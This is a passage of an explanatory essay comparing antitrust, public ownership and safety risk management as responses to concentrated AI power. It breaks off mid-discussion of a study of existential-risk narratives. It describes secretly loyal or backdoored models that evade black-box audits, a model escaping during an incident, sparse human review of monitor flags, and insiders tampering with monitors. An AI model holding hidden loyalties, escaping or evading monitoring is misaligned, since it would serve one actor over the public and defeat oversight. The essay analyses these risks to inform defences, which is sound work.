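# Antitrust, Public Ownership and Risk Management as Responses to Concentrated Power in AI

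## What is concentrated in AI, and two ways to respond

A small number of companies control most of what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs. A few design and make the specialised chips, and a few rent out the data centres that house them. Both supply the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models are computer programs that produce text, code or images on request. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google.

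Two groups worry about concentrated power in AI but propose different responses. AI safety researchers mostly see concentrated control as one of several routes to catastrophe, and they propose tests, safeguards and rules for developers. Competition lawyers and critics of the large technology companies are mostly concerned with who owns the industry and who can enter it, and they propose antitrust cases, public alternatives and democratic control. The two groups often use "concentration" to mean different things, so it helps to describe the industry first.

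### The layers of the industry

*Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Sitaraman and Narechania, divides the industry into four layers, from the bottom up: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. Companies in each layer buy from those in the layers beneath. At the time of the paper, ChatGPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in the data centres of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, on processors that Nvidia designed and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made. Hardware is really two layers, because some companies design chips and others make them.

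Nvidia leads chip design. Sitaraman and Narechania collected press estimates from 2023 that gave it 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI processors. Its share may be lower now, because buyers have placed enormous orders elsewhere. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports from the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering that the company uses chips designed by Google and Amazon and has $161.2 billion in equipment leases with Broadcom, another chip company. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, still sees Nvidia as having its own strategic position because of its software as well as its chips.

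TSMC leads in chip manufacturing. It had 58.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in 2022, against 15.8 per cent for Samsung in second place, and at that time only these two companies could make the smallest and most powerful chips. Printing such chips requires lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, at $150 million to $200 million each.

Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out computers in large data centres. Azure took in $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026 and Google Cloud $30.7 billion, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), although Google's figure includes subscriptions to office software. Very large customers can also get computing power elsewhere. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from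 SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, and also rents Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud firms, Nscale and Lambda.

The lead in models changes hands more often. After Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. Only a quarter earlier, Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI. This is one close observer's opinion and may soon be out of date, but it suggests that a few firms are still competing, with no settled winner.

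Applications, the programs people use, come from many more companies. Some of these companies build on freely published models, but many others rent access to a proprietary model, often from a company that sells a competing application. Marciniak concludes more generally that a choice of products can hide a shortage of suppliers, because several models may depend on the same cloud provider or chipmaker.

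### Why scale favours few firms

Training a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with a million customers must recover $1,000 from each, while one with a hundred million must recover only $10 from each. The larger developer can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on its next model.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts Anthropic's costs for chips, data centres, power and related infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Part of that money goes on serving customers and rises with use, so a newcomer would not need the whole sum to enter the market, but it would still need a great deal of money before its first sale. Marciniak describes how the advantage then compounds, because computing power makes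 better models possible, better models bring in customers, and their money pays for more computing power.

Narechania argued in earlier work that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Events so far fit a market with a few firms better than a monopoly. Anthropic's first-half revenue rose from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026, which would be hard to explain if the largest developer had an unbeatable cost advantage.

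Chips are also scarce. Anthropic told investors that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, so large buyers reserve capacity years ahead. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, on top of its existing contracts, for Google-designed processors that will arrive between 2028 and 2031. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases came to about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Universities and start-ups that cannot sign contracts on this scale have to use whatever capacity remains. Leaving a cloud provider is also expensive, because providers charge for moving data out and tie customers into multi-year contracts.

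A developer without its own cloud business can meet these costs only with outside funding, much of which has come from the suppliers.

### Suppliers as shareholders

Microsoft set the pattern in 2019. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, and became its only cloud provider and the exclusive supplier of its technology to businesses. They began to loosen those terms in October 2025, and OpenAI can now buy from Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 27 per cent after that restructuring and has fallen since.

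Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, hold large stakes in Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. The figures below for those stakes come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

| Shareholder and developer | Share of the company | Computing the developer has promised to buy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 24% (September 2026) | An additional $250 billion from Azure, agreed in October 2025 | Infobae |
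| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7%, without votes (November 2026) | $110 billion through 2036 | Asianet Newsable; Alba and colleagues |
| Alphabet in Anthropic | 13.7%, without votes (November 2026) | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | Asianet Newsable; Alba and colleagues |

Amazon also owns notes, a kind of loan that it can exchange for shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8 per cent. Microsoft has backed both rivals, having announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2025. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that when Anthropic went public, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC and the memory-chip maker Micron together bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale. Chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers therefore all own part of the same developer.

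Critics call such arrangements circular, because a supplier's investment can come back to it as a customer's payment. This description is only partly right for Anthropic so far, because the company had not yet spent most of its investors' money. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That money may still return to suppliers through Anthropic's purchase commitments.

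Microsoft and OpenAI also depend on each other, and Microsoft has too much business with OpenAI to cut it off lightly. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. In January, OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the $625 billion of business that Microsoft's customers had contracted for, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*.

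Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic but do not control it. Their shares carry no votes, and a company that the founders run holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. The cloud companies do have commercial leverage. They sell Anthropic its computing power, they compete with it, and their marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and might favour their own models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes a further warning that Anthropic's reliance on a few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute". Companies try to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are evidence only of what the cloud companies could do.

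### Three things "concentration" can mean

In economics, concentration means that a market has few sellers. It matters because it can give a firm market power, the ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing its customers. Most of the facts above concern concentration in this sense. (Whether any of these markets is a monopoly in law is a separate question.)

People also use "concentration" to mean private influence over politics. Sitaraman and Narechania argue that an AI oligopoly would add control over information to the lobbying power that large companies already have. The research they cite is about wealthy people and interest groups in American politics generally, so applying it to AI companies is an inference, though a plausible one. Marciniak describes a similar kind of influence, which he calls private governance. A company's terms of service can decide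 what research people may do with a model, or who loses an account, and those affected have little chance to negotiate. He sees the greatest danger where a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. He does not consider size wrongful in itself, and he says that concentration alone violates no one's rights. His article is a narrative review, so it offers a way to identify such cases but does not count them.

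"Power concentration" is the broad term for a small group gaining control over others who cannot check or undo it. Market power is a limited form of it. In the gravest form, a small group could rule without the consent of everyone else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, classifies a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, one from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

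ASML shows how much these meanings can differ. It is the only seller of a machine that every maker of the smallest chips needs, so its market is about as concentrated as a market can be. It can charge high prices and make customers wait, but it has no police or army, cannot tax anyone, and must obey Dutch courts. Conversely, a group that used AI to take over a government would not first need a large share of any market, so a competition authority could report healthy competition until the takeover.

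### Two responses

The safety response is a form of risk management, which means naming a hazard, setting a level of concern, testing for it, adding safeguards and reporting the result. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons decides how much help would be too much, tests whether its model gives that much, and blocks the dangerous answers before release. Grey and Segerie sort hazards by cause. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to do harm, and misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They class power concentration as a systemic risk, meaning one that arises from the way AI spreads through society. They argue for acting early because an irreversible mistake leaves no chance to learn from it and correct it.

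This method works less well for power concentration than for weapons. Grey and Segerie themselves say that systemic risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly, and that responsibility for them is spread over many actors. A developer can test a model for knowledge of pathogens, but can't find out by testing it whether too few companies own the data centres.

The competition response starts from that ownership. The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration*, a brief from an anti-monopoly campaign group, calls on governments to block harmful mergers and partnerships, break up monopolists where necessary and regulate cloud computing as a public utility. Much of this programme is antitrust (usually called competition law outside the United States), the law against monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements between rivals that restrict competition. Sitaraman and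 Narechania think lawsuits alone are too slow, because litigants bring them case by case, after the harm. They would add rules that shape the market in advance, such as structural separation, which bars one company from owning two layers of an industry.

Other proposals make the state a provider or an owner. A public option is a publicly provided service that exists alongside private ones and that anyone may use instead, such as a public library. According to Sitaraman and Narechania, a government that merely bought cloud time from Amazon for its researchers would not have created a public option and might strengthen Amazon's position. Public ownership means that a public body holds some or all of a company's shares or assets, with or without voting control. A government with non-voting shares, like Amazon's in Anthropic, would have a claim on part of the company's value but no say in what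 it did.

The two responses lead people to look for different evidence about the same company. A safety researcher studying Anthropic wants to know what its models can do and whether the safeguards hold, and has little interest in Google's 13.7 per cent stake. A competition lawyer starts with that stake and has no particular reason to ask about pathogens. Yet the two responses share some tools. Sitaraman and Narechania's list includes licences for developers, partly on grounds of safety. They acknowledge that licensing restricts entry to a market, so a licence strict enough to exclude reckless developers could also exclude small ones.

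## How AI could let a few people seize power, and the safety measures against it

Much of AI safety concerns AI systems that escape human control, but safety researchers also describe how people who control AI could use it to gain power over others and take control of a country. *Extreme power concentration*, written by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is a systematic introduction. Hadshar worries that a handful of people could end up making every important decision about the future. No company or country comes close to that much power today. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, about $680 billion a year, which is roughly 0.6 per cent of world output, and even this overstates its share because revenue includes the cost of goods that Walmart buys from others. No country produces more than a quarter of world output.

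### How AI reduces the need for other people

As AI takes over more kinds of work, employers could need fewer workers, and a larger share of income could go to the owners of capital, such as computers and factories. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance of all human occupations being fully automated by 2116. The two questions are close in meaning but the answers are 69 years apart, so the survey is a weak guide to timing. Wages could also rise for a while if a few jobs that only people can do limit how much the rest of the economy can produce. Owners of capital might still gain more than workers, because they could turn money directly into labour by running more AI systems.

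Automation also reduces the number of people a large undertaking needs. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of organisations that large must persuade most of their staff that the work is worth doing, or at least acceptable. A group with a large AI workforce could act without persuading so many people. The best-equipped groups would gain most, and companies already use some models internally that they do not release to the public.

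Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement could speed up the work that leads to the next one, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. A company that reached this point a few months before its rivals might build a lead they could never close. In the survey that 80,000 Hours cites, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence.

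There is some evidence that AI companies have begun to transfer research work from their staff to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what developers have disclosed about this. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, are worried mainly about agents with goals of their own. But the figures are also relevant to seizures of power by people, because employees who neither do nor read most of the work have less chance to notice an improper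 order and refuse it.

The evidence for a lasting lead is much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic each had the best model at different times within a few months of 2026, even though both were already using AI heavily in their research. A self-reinforcing lead may appear only once that research is almost fully automated, which developers expect in 2027 or 2028, or it may never appear.

### From economic strength to political control

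80,000 Hours describes several ways a company with the best AI could escape control by governments, courts and voters, including by amassing wealth. Workers earn about half of world income, or roughly $50 trillion a year. If AI did most of their work and one company controlled the AI, much of that money could go to the company instead. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would no longer depend on its citizens' work or taxes, so it would have less financial reason to look after them, and elections could matter less even if they continued.

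In a more extreme version, one company or country grows until it is richer than the rest of the world combined. To do this, it would need to begin with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. Walmart's share of world output is 0.6 per cent, far below the starting share required.

Powerful people could also make it harder for the public to understand what is happening and organise against them. AI advisers might favour the companies that made them, by design or by accident of training, and lobbyists might use AI to tailor a campaign to each legislator. Hadshar considers this the least studied part of the account, and it is unclear how well such campaigns would work on people who expect them.

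She combines these ideas in a fictional scenario. A company called Apex AI gains three of the nine seats on a council that oversees all American AI development, and it supplies the council's computer systems and AI advisers. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex 60 per cent of the computing power used for AI in the United States. The council's models forecast economic collapse if he goes ahead, and he drops the idea. The scenario is not evidence of how likely these events are. Notably, though, a safety researcher made the failure of merger control a turning point in it.

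This account differs from a complaint about monopoly because it claims that the winners could make their position permanent. Workers gain no leverage by striking when machines do the work, and an uprising has little force against an army of machines. An AI-run government might keep applying a dictator's values after the dictator's death. If only one power remained in the world, no foreign rival could threaten it. A competition authority can try to undo a bad merger after allowing it, but a seizure of power of this kind might be irreversible.

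80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay dispersed. AI may prove less capable than its makers hope, and voters, journalists and most people with power would have strong reasons to resist. Unreliable AI could also deter plotters, who might fear that their own systems would turn on them.

### Which human checks AI could remove

History suggests that a coup needs few participants. According to 80,000 Hours, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. These small groups succeeded because the rest of the army didn't intervene. Plotters therefore need a few people to help and many more to do nothing, and in mature democracies they almost never get both.

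Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden discuss deliberate seizures of power more fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. It focuses on AI systems that are loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A president who plans to stay in office illegally has to worry that soldiers will disobey an order to fire on a crowd, or go over to the other side. Military AI openly trained to obey the president, even when the orders are unlawful, would remove that risk. This matters only if armies let machines make lethal decisions. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon with no human in the loop by 2030.

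A human conspiracy recruits people one at a time, and any of them may inform on the rest. Someone who secretly altered an AI model to be loyal to them would avoid this risk, because every copy of the model would be an accomplice. However, an AI system's loyalty may be harder to conceal than a human spy's. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* contrasts human sleeper agents, who can plan without putting anything into words, write private notes or meet in secret, with AI models, whose developers can record what they write and examine their internal workings. The worry is that models may become good at hiding their aims before researchers become good at detecting them.

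Exclusive access to the strongest AI weakens the people who would resist a seizure of power. Opposition parties, courts and newspapers employ people about as able as those who work for the government, so they can usually understand what it is doing and respond. If only a few executives or officials could use the strongest AI for strategy, persuasion and hacking, their opponents might not understand the plan until it had succeeded. A large enough advantage in hacking might also let those few disable or take over many military systems at once.

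In all of these cases, somebody intends to take power. Grey and Segerie reserve the term "systemic risk" for threats that no single actor intended. In their scheme, an executive's coup would count as misuse, while a slow decline in voters' influence would be systemic. Most of the technical safeguards that follow are designed to prevent such a coup and would do much less about the slow decline.

### The proposed safeguards

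An audit for hidden loyalties checks whether someone has trained a model to favour a particular person or organisation. Auditors can question the model and observe its behaviour, which researchers call black-box testing. With deeper access, they can also inspect the training data and the model's internal calculations. 80,000 Hours considers these audits one of the more practical measures, partly because they would also help detect dangerous goals that nobody chose to give a model.

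Developers can also publish the rules they train their models to follow, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. Outsiders can then look for situations in which the rules would allow a model to help with an illegal seizure of power. Publication helps only with loyalties that the developer admits to. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with a loyalty written into a published document, but a secret one is meant to avoid both. A related proposal is to train AI systems to obey the law even when their owner orders otherwise. This would hinder a general planning a coup, but it is less useful against a ruler who controls the legislature and can change the law first.

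Wider access would address the gap in capabilities. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best systems broadly when that is safe. When it is not, as with a system that can help design a biological weapon, developers could still give access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that no one group had much stronger AI than the rest. Congressional staff could then examine a government's plans with the same tools the government had used to make them. The choice of trusted bodies would be contentious. More data centres in democracies outside the United States would also spread access, by giving other countries the means to run AI themselves.

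The remaining safeguards apply inside the company, which has its strongest models before anyone else does. A developer can require approval for certain uses, log what each person asks a model to do, and protect employees who report misconduct. Logs are useful only if someone reads them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff review about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people see no more than about 0.0001 per cent of all agent activity at the company. Other AI systems do the rest of the checking, so an insider who could tamper with the monitor could hide a great deal.

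The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped in that incident. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20 per cent more computing. The monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving models, but a record of what models do is also a first step towards recording who told them to do it.

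Better security against intruders slows the spread of AI to rivals, which favours whoever is ahead, but it also makes it harder for an insider or a spy to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system. 80,000 Hours expects the second effect to be larger, though this is a judgement unsupported by measurement.

These ideas are at an early stage. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and one public grant programme, worth $4 million. It does not claim that its whole list of measures would be enough.

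### A hidden loyalty in a government's AI

A hypothetical case shows how well each stage of risk management fits this hazard. Suppose the chief executive of a frontier AI developer secretly has the company's main model trained to favour him. A government then buys the model, and its ministries use it to draft policy, compare bids for contracts and screen job applicants.

Governments already rely on AI enough to make the setting realistic. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

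*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of the people who use or inspect it. The loyalty may be narrow, so that a specific signal triggers a specific action, or broad, so that the model looks for opportunities to advance those interests in everything it does.

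The word "intentionally" is a problem because it excludes accidental favouritism from the definition. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty under the definition, but a minister asking it for advice would have received the same slanted answer as if the favouritism had been deliberate. A government would do better to test for favouritism first and investigate the motive afterwards.

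**Setting a level of concern.** Unlike the danger of help with a biological weapon, the danger of a hidden loyalty depends heavily on where the model is used. A bias that would be a nuisance in a translation service could affect who commands a regiment if the model advises on military appointments. The government in the example might therefore base its threshold on the decisions the model influences, and require stricter testing before the model can advise on appointments or act without a person's approval.

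Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence and awareness of their situation to scheme on someone's behalf across many settings, but that simpler attacks, in which a trigger phrase sets off a particular harmful behaviour, are already feasible. If they are right, the executive could have a crude version of his loyal model now and might have the sophisticated one within a few years.

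**Testing.** An auditor could give the model a set of contract bids from a company that the executive owns, and a comparable set from a company with no connection to him. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends comparisons of this kind. Suppose that the model approves 60 per cent of the ordinary bids and 62 per cent of the executive's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the auditor needs about

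n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38) ÷ (0.02)² ≈ 9,300

bids in each set. With only 1,000 in each, chance alone would often produce a difference of two percentage points. Yet a bias of that size, applied to 10,000 bids, would hand the executive about 200 extra contracts. Auditors can reduce the number by reusing each bid with only the company's name changed, and AI makes it cheap to generate test cases, so the statistics are an obstacle that money can overcome.

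A model that favours the executive only when it sees a particular signal is harder to detect, because it will pass ordinary tests. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow loyalties into Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models. With realistic levels of access, black-box auditors could not tell the altered models from normal ones. Questioning the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the general form of the loyalty. Researchers have not yet established whether anyone can build broad loyalties with current methods, so the experiment is stronger evidence that audits can miss a secret loyalty than that the executive's plan would succeed.

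There is also some reason for optimism, because a secret loyalty has a beneficiary and the list of people rich or powerful enough to plant one is fairly short. An auditor can work through that list, which is impossible when looking for an unknown goal that a model might have developed by accident. With access to the model's internals, the auditor could also look for signs that it gives one person special weight in its decisions. But a model that merely knows a lot about a famous executive may show similar signs.

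Banerjee and Aarne recommend several layers of safeguards: secure the systems on which developers train models, keep auditable records of the training data, examine the finished model, and monitor it in use in case the earlier checks failed. Because the intruder may be the company's own boss, as in the example, *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that nobody, including executives, should have automatic access to the training process. An order from the chief executive to change the model would need the same checks as one from a new employee.

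The government can also protect itself by buying from several companies, so that one compromised model reaches only some ministries, and by getting its testing tools from a company other than the one that sold it the model. The suppliers would have to be independent of one another, because five ministries using five different assistants gain little protection if all five assistants run on the same model.

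Under an ordinary safety process, the testers would report their finding to the company's management, which would put the executive in charge of the response to his own plot. The finding needs to reach someone outside the company who can stop the government from using the model. After the discovery, the government would also have to review appointments and contracts, some of which it could no longer reverse. Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar problem in a fictional case, where a company finds after nine months that its coding model has been inserting flaws, and every program from that period becomes suspect.

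### What company safety frameworks cover

Frontier developers publish frameworks describing which dangers they test for and how they will respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also lists areas that the company is still studying. This list covers long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks, but does not include power concentration.

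The framework covers some of the capabilities that would be useful in a coup. For example, a cybersecurity test might reveal that a model can break into military computers. Persuasion is also relevant, but OpenAI moved it out of the framework and now deals with it through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The restrictions on campaigning govern what customers do with OpenAI's products, so they are a poor defence against the company's own leadership.

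OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it attributed the decision to the Hugging Face incident, early evidence that a coming model might reach the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity, and rapid progress in its own research. It promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment, which address what a model might do but don't settle who may give it orders.

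Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with a section on external review. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it has the power to approve the choice of reviewers. This is relevant to seizures of power, whatever hazards the reports discuss, because executives no longer fully control decisions about outside review. The company still produces the reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed them as a gain in transparency and noted that they rely largely on self-reporting.

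### When the company doing the assessment is the danger

Capability thresholds don't take into account who controls a model. Two companies could have identical models but different rules for changing their training. One might require the agreement of several people who can't dismiss one another, while the other lets its founder make changes alone. Both models would get the same score on a test of biological knowledge. Likewise, Claude's test results would be the same if one founder alone held the voting majority that Anthropic's founders now share.

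This objection is correct about the thresholds now in use, but it does not rule out risk management as a method. A framework could include thresholds for control, such as a requirement that no single person be able to alter a model's training, switch off its monitoring or use an unreleased model without leaving a record. An inspector can check such conditions, perhaps more easily than anyone can check a model for a hidden loyalty. They would limit how a powerful company can act, but they would not reduce its market share or bring in new competitors.

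The conflict of interest is harder to deal with. Executives decide what their company tests, who sees the results and how much it publishes, and an executive who wanted power would be the least likely to look for evidence of it. The usual proposal is to bring in outsiders. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot in which a new US government office would work with AI companies to search for hidden behaviour in their models and develop defences. Its budget would be more than 60 times that of the grant programme 80,000 Hours had found. Banerjee and Aarne want intelligence agencies to test developers' security, and specialist companies to try to corrupt models so that defenders can learn from the attempts. Pistillo and colleagues propose that developers report directly to government on how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI.

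80,000 Hours warns that outside auditors may not get enough access to find a hidden loyalty in an AI model, and that if one company is far ahead, nobody else may have AI good enough to examine its models. A legal right of inspection would be more durable than access that depends on the company's goodwill, which the company could withdraw just when the auditors became inconvenient.

80,000 Hours concedes that stronger oversight of companies could make it easier for government officials to seize power, even though it makes a coup by a company executive harder. A president who receives every report on the strongest models and appoints their inspectors has an advantage over everyone else. The best available answer is to divide the oversight. If developers report to the legislature and independent auditors as well as the executive branch, a president cannot suppress a finding by dismissing one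 official. Even this depends on working institutions, because people already in authority may be able to remove safeguards that get in their way.

Evaluators also need somebody who will act on what they find. A government that learned its AI model had a hidden loyalty would have to stop using it quickly in every ministry, perhaps during a crisis. It could do so only if it had a replacement from a company that did not depend on the original model's developer.

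## The critics' case that concentrated AI is a question of ownership and competition

Even a safety plan depends partly on competition, because it requires a replacement supplier. Some critics of the industry go much further and think ownership and competition are the main problem with AI, and would remain so even if every model passed its safety tests.

The fullest version of their case is the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025). AI Now is a research group that studies the power of technology companies. Other critics include the Open Markets Institute and its director for Europe, Max von Thun; Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal; and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

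1. A few companies already have power over AI and already harm people with it, so governments should not wait for signs of a catastrophe.
2. Talk of extreme risk gives those companies a privileged part in writing the rules.
3. Safety rules govern what an AI system does and leave the companies to decide what gets built.
4. Private control of so important a technology lacks democratic authority, even when it is competent.
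5. Therefore governments should act now on who owns AI and who can compete in it, and should not rely on safety rules.

AI Now makes all of these claims. Von Thun and the Open Markets Institute write mostly about monopoly and the companies' influence over regulation, Whittaker about democratic authority, and Acemoglu and Johnson about who chooses the direction of technology. Some of these critics work together or publish one another, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

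One can accept some of the premises without the others. For example, a government could prosecute a monopolist and still take extreme risks seriously. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that new owners or more competitors would reduce the harm. That is true of only some of the harms the critics describe.

### Power that companies already have

The AI Now Institute's evidence is about things that have already happened. Software companies added AI features to business subscriptions that their customers could not easily leave, and raised the price. Retailers and employers use personal data to set individual prices and wages. New York spent millions of dollars on MyCity AI tools that did little for the public. The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* also cites the xAI data centre in Memphis, which residents oppose because it is near historically Black neighbourhoods that already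 have high rates of cancer and asthma.

Only some of these harms come from concentration. The subscription price rise is a plain case of market power, but an unfair hiring program does the same damage whether it was sold by a giant or by one of many small vendors. Caffarra (2024) makes the same distinction in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*. She expects discrimination and unsafe products mostly among the many companies that build applications, where market power is not the issue and consumer protection law is the right tool. She locates market power further up the supply chain, among the few companies that own computing power and large models. Much of AI Now's evidence therefore supports regulating how people use AI more than it supports breaking up the companies that make it.

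The case for acting early is stronger. Caffarra, who supports tougher enforcement, says that European cases against Google took more than a decade and did little to change its conduct. Over the same period, competition authorities approved many purchases of small companies that might have become rivals. In a November 2023 commentary for the European Policy Centre, von Thun and Georg Riekeles warned that the market for AI models could become concentrated in the same way, because a company with more users gets more data, which it can use to attract still more users. Three years later, no single developer dominates, but the newer developers still depend on the older technology companies for money and computing power. This does not surprise Whittaker, who concluded years ago, according to TIME's *Meredith Whittaker*, that modern AI grew out of the data and computers that the winners of the online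 surveillance business already owned.

Later events have weakened some of AI Now's claims. In June 2025 it called the industry a bubble and wrote that AI had no profitable uses, even on the horizon. Anthropic's revenue has since risen sharply, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), which is hostile to the company, reports that it has had two profitable quarters in a row. A crash is still possible, but AI Now's argument about power does not depend on a bubble, and a profitable developer has more influence than a failing one.

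Safety researchers can accept most of the critics' case and reply that market power and a seizure of power differ in degree. American courts have ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology, and the Justice Department asked for the sale of its Chrome browser. This was possible because Google did not control the courts, but anyone who used AI to take over a government would control its courts too.

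The remedies also differ. Separating cloud companies from model developers would not stop a founder from secretly training a model to favour him, and an audit for hidden loyalties would not affect the price of office software. A safety threshold does not require anyone else to wait, since a competition authority can open a case regardless of the test results. The complaint about waiting is fair only against governments that treat safety rules as a reason to do nothing else.

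### Whether talk of extreme risk distracts from present harm

Many critics think that warnings about human extinction distract from harms people suffer now. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Whittaker made a version of it in an interview with Fast Company Middle East, suggesting that wealthy investors call a risk existential when it might threaten their own position but don't use the word for what happens to precarious workers.

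*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, all on either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

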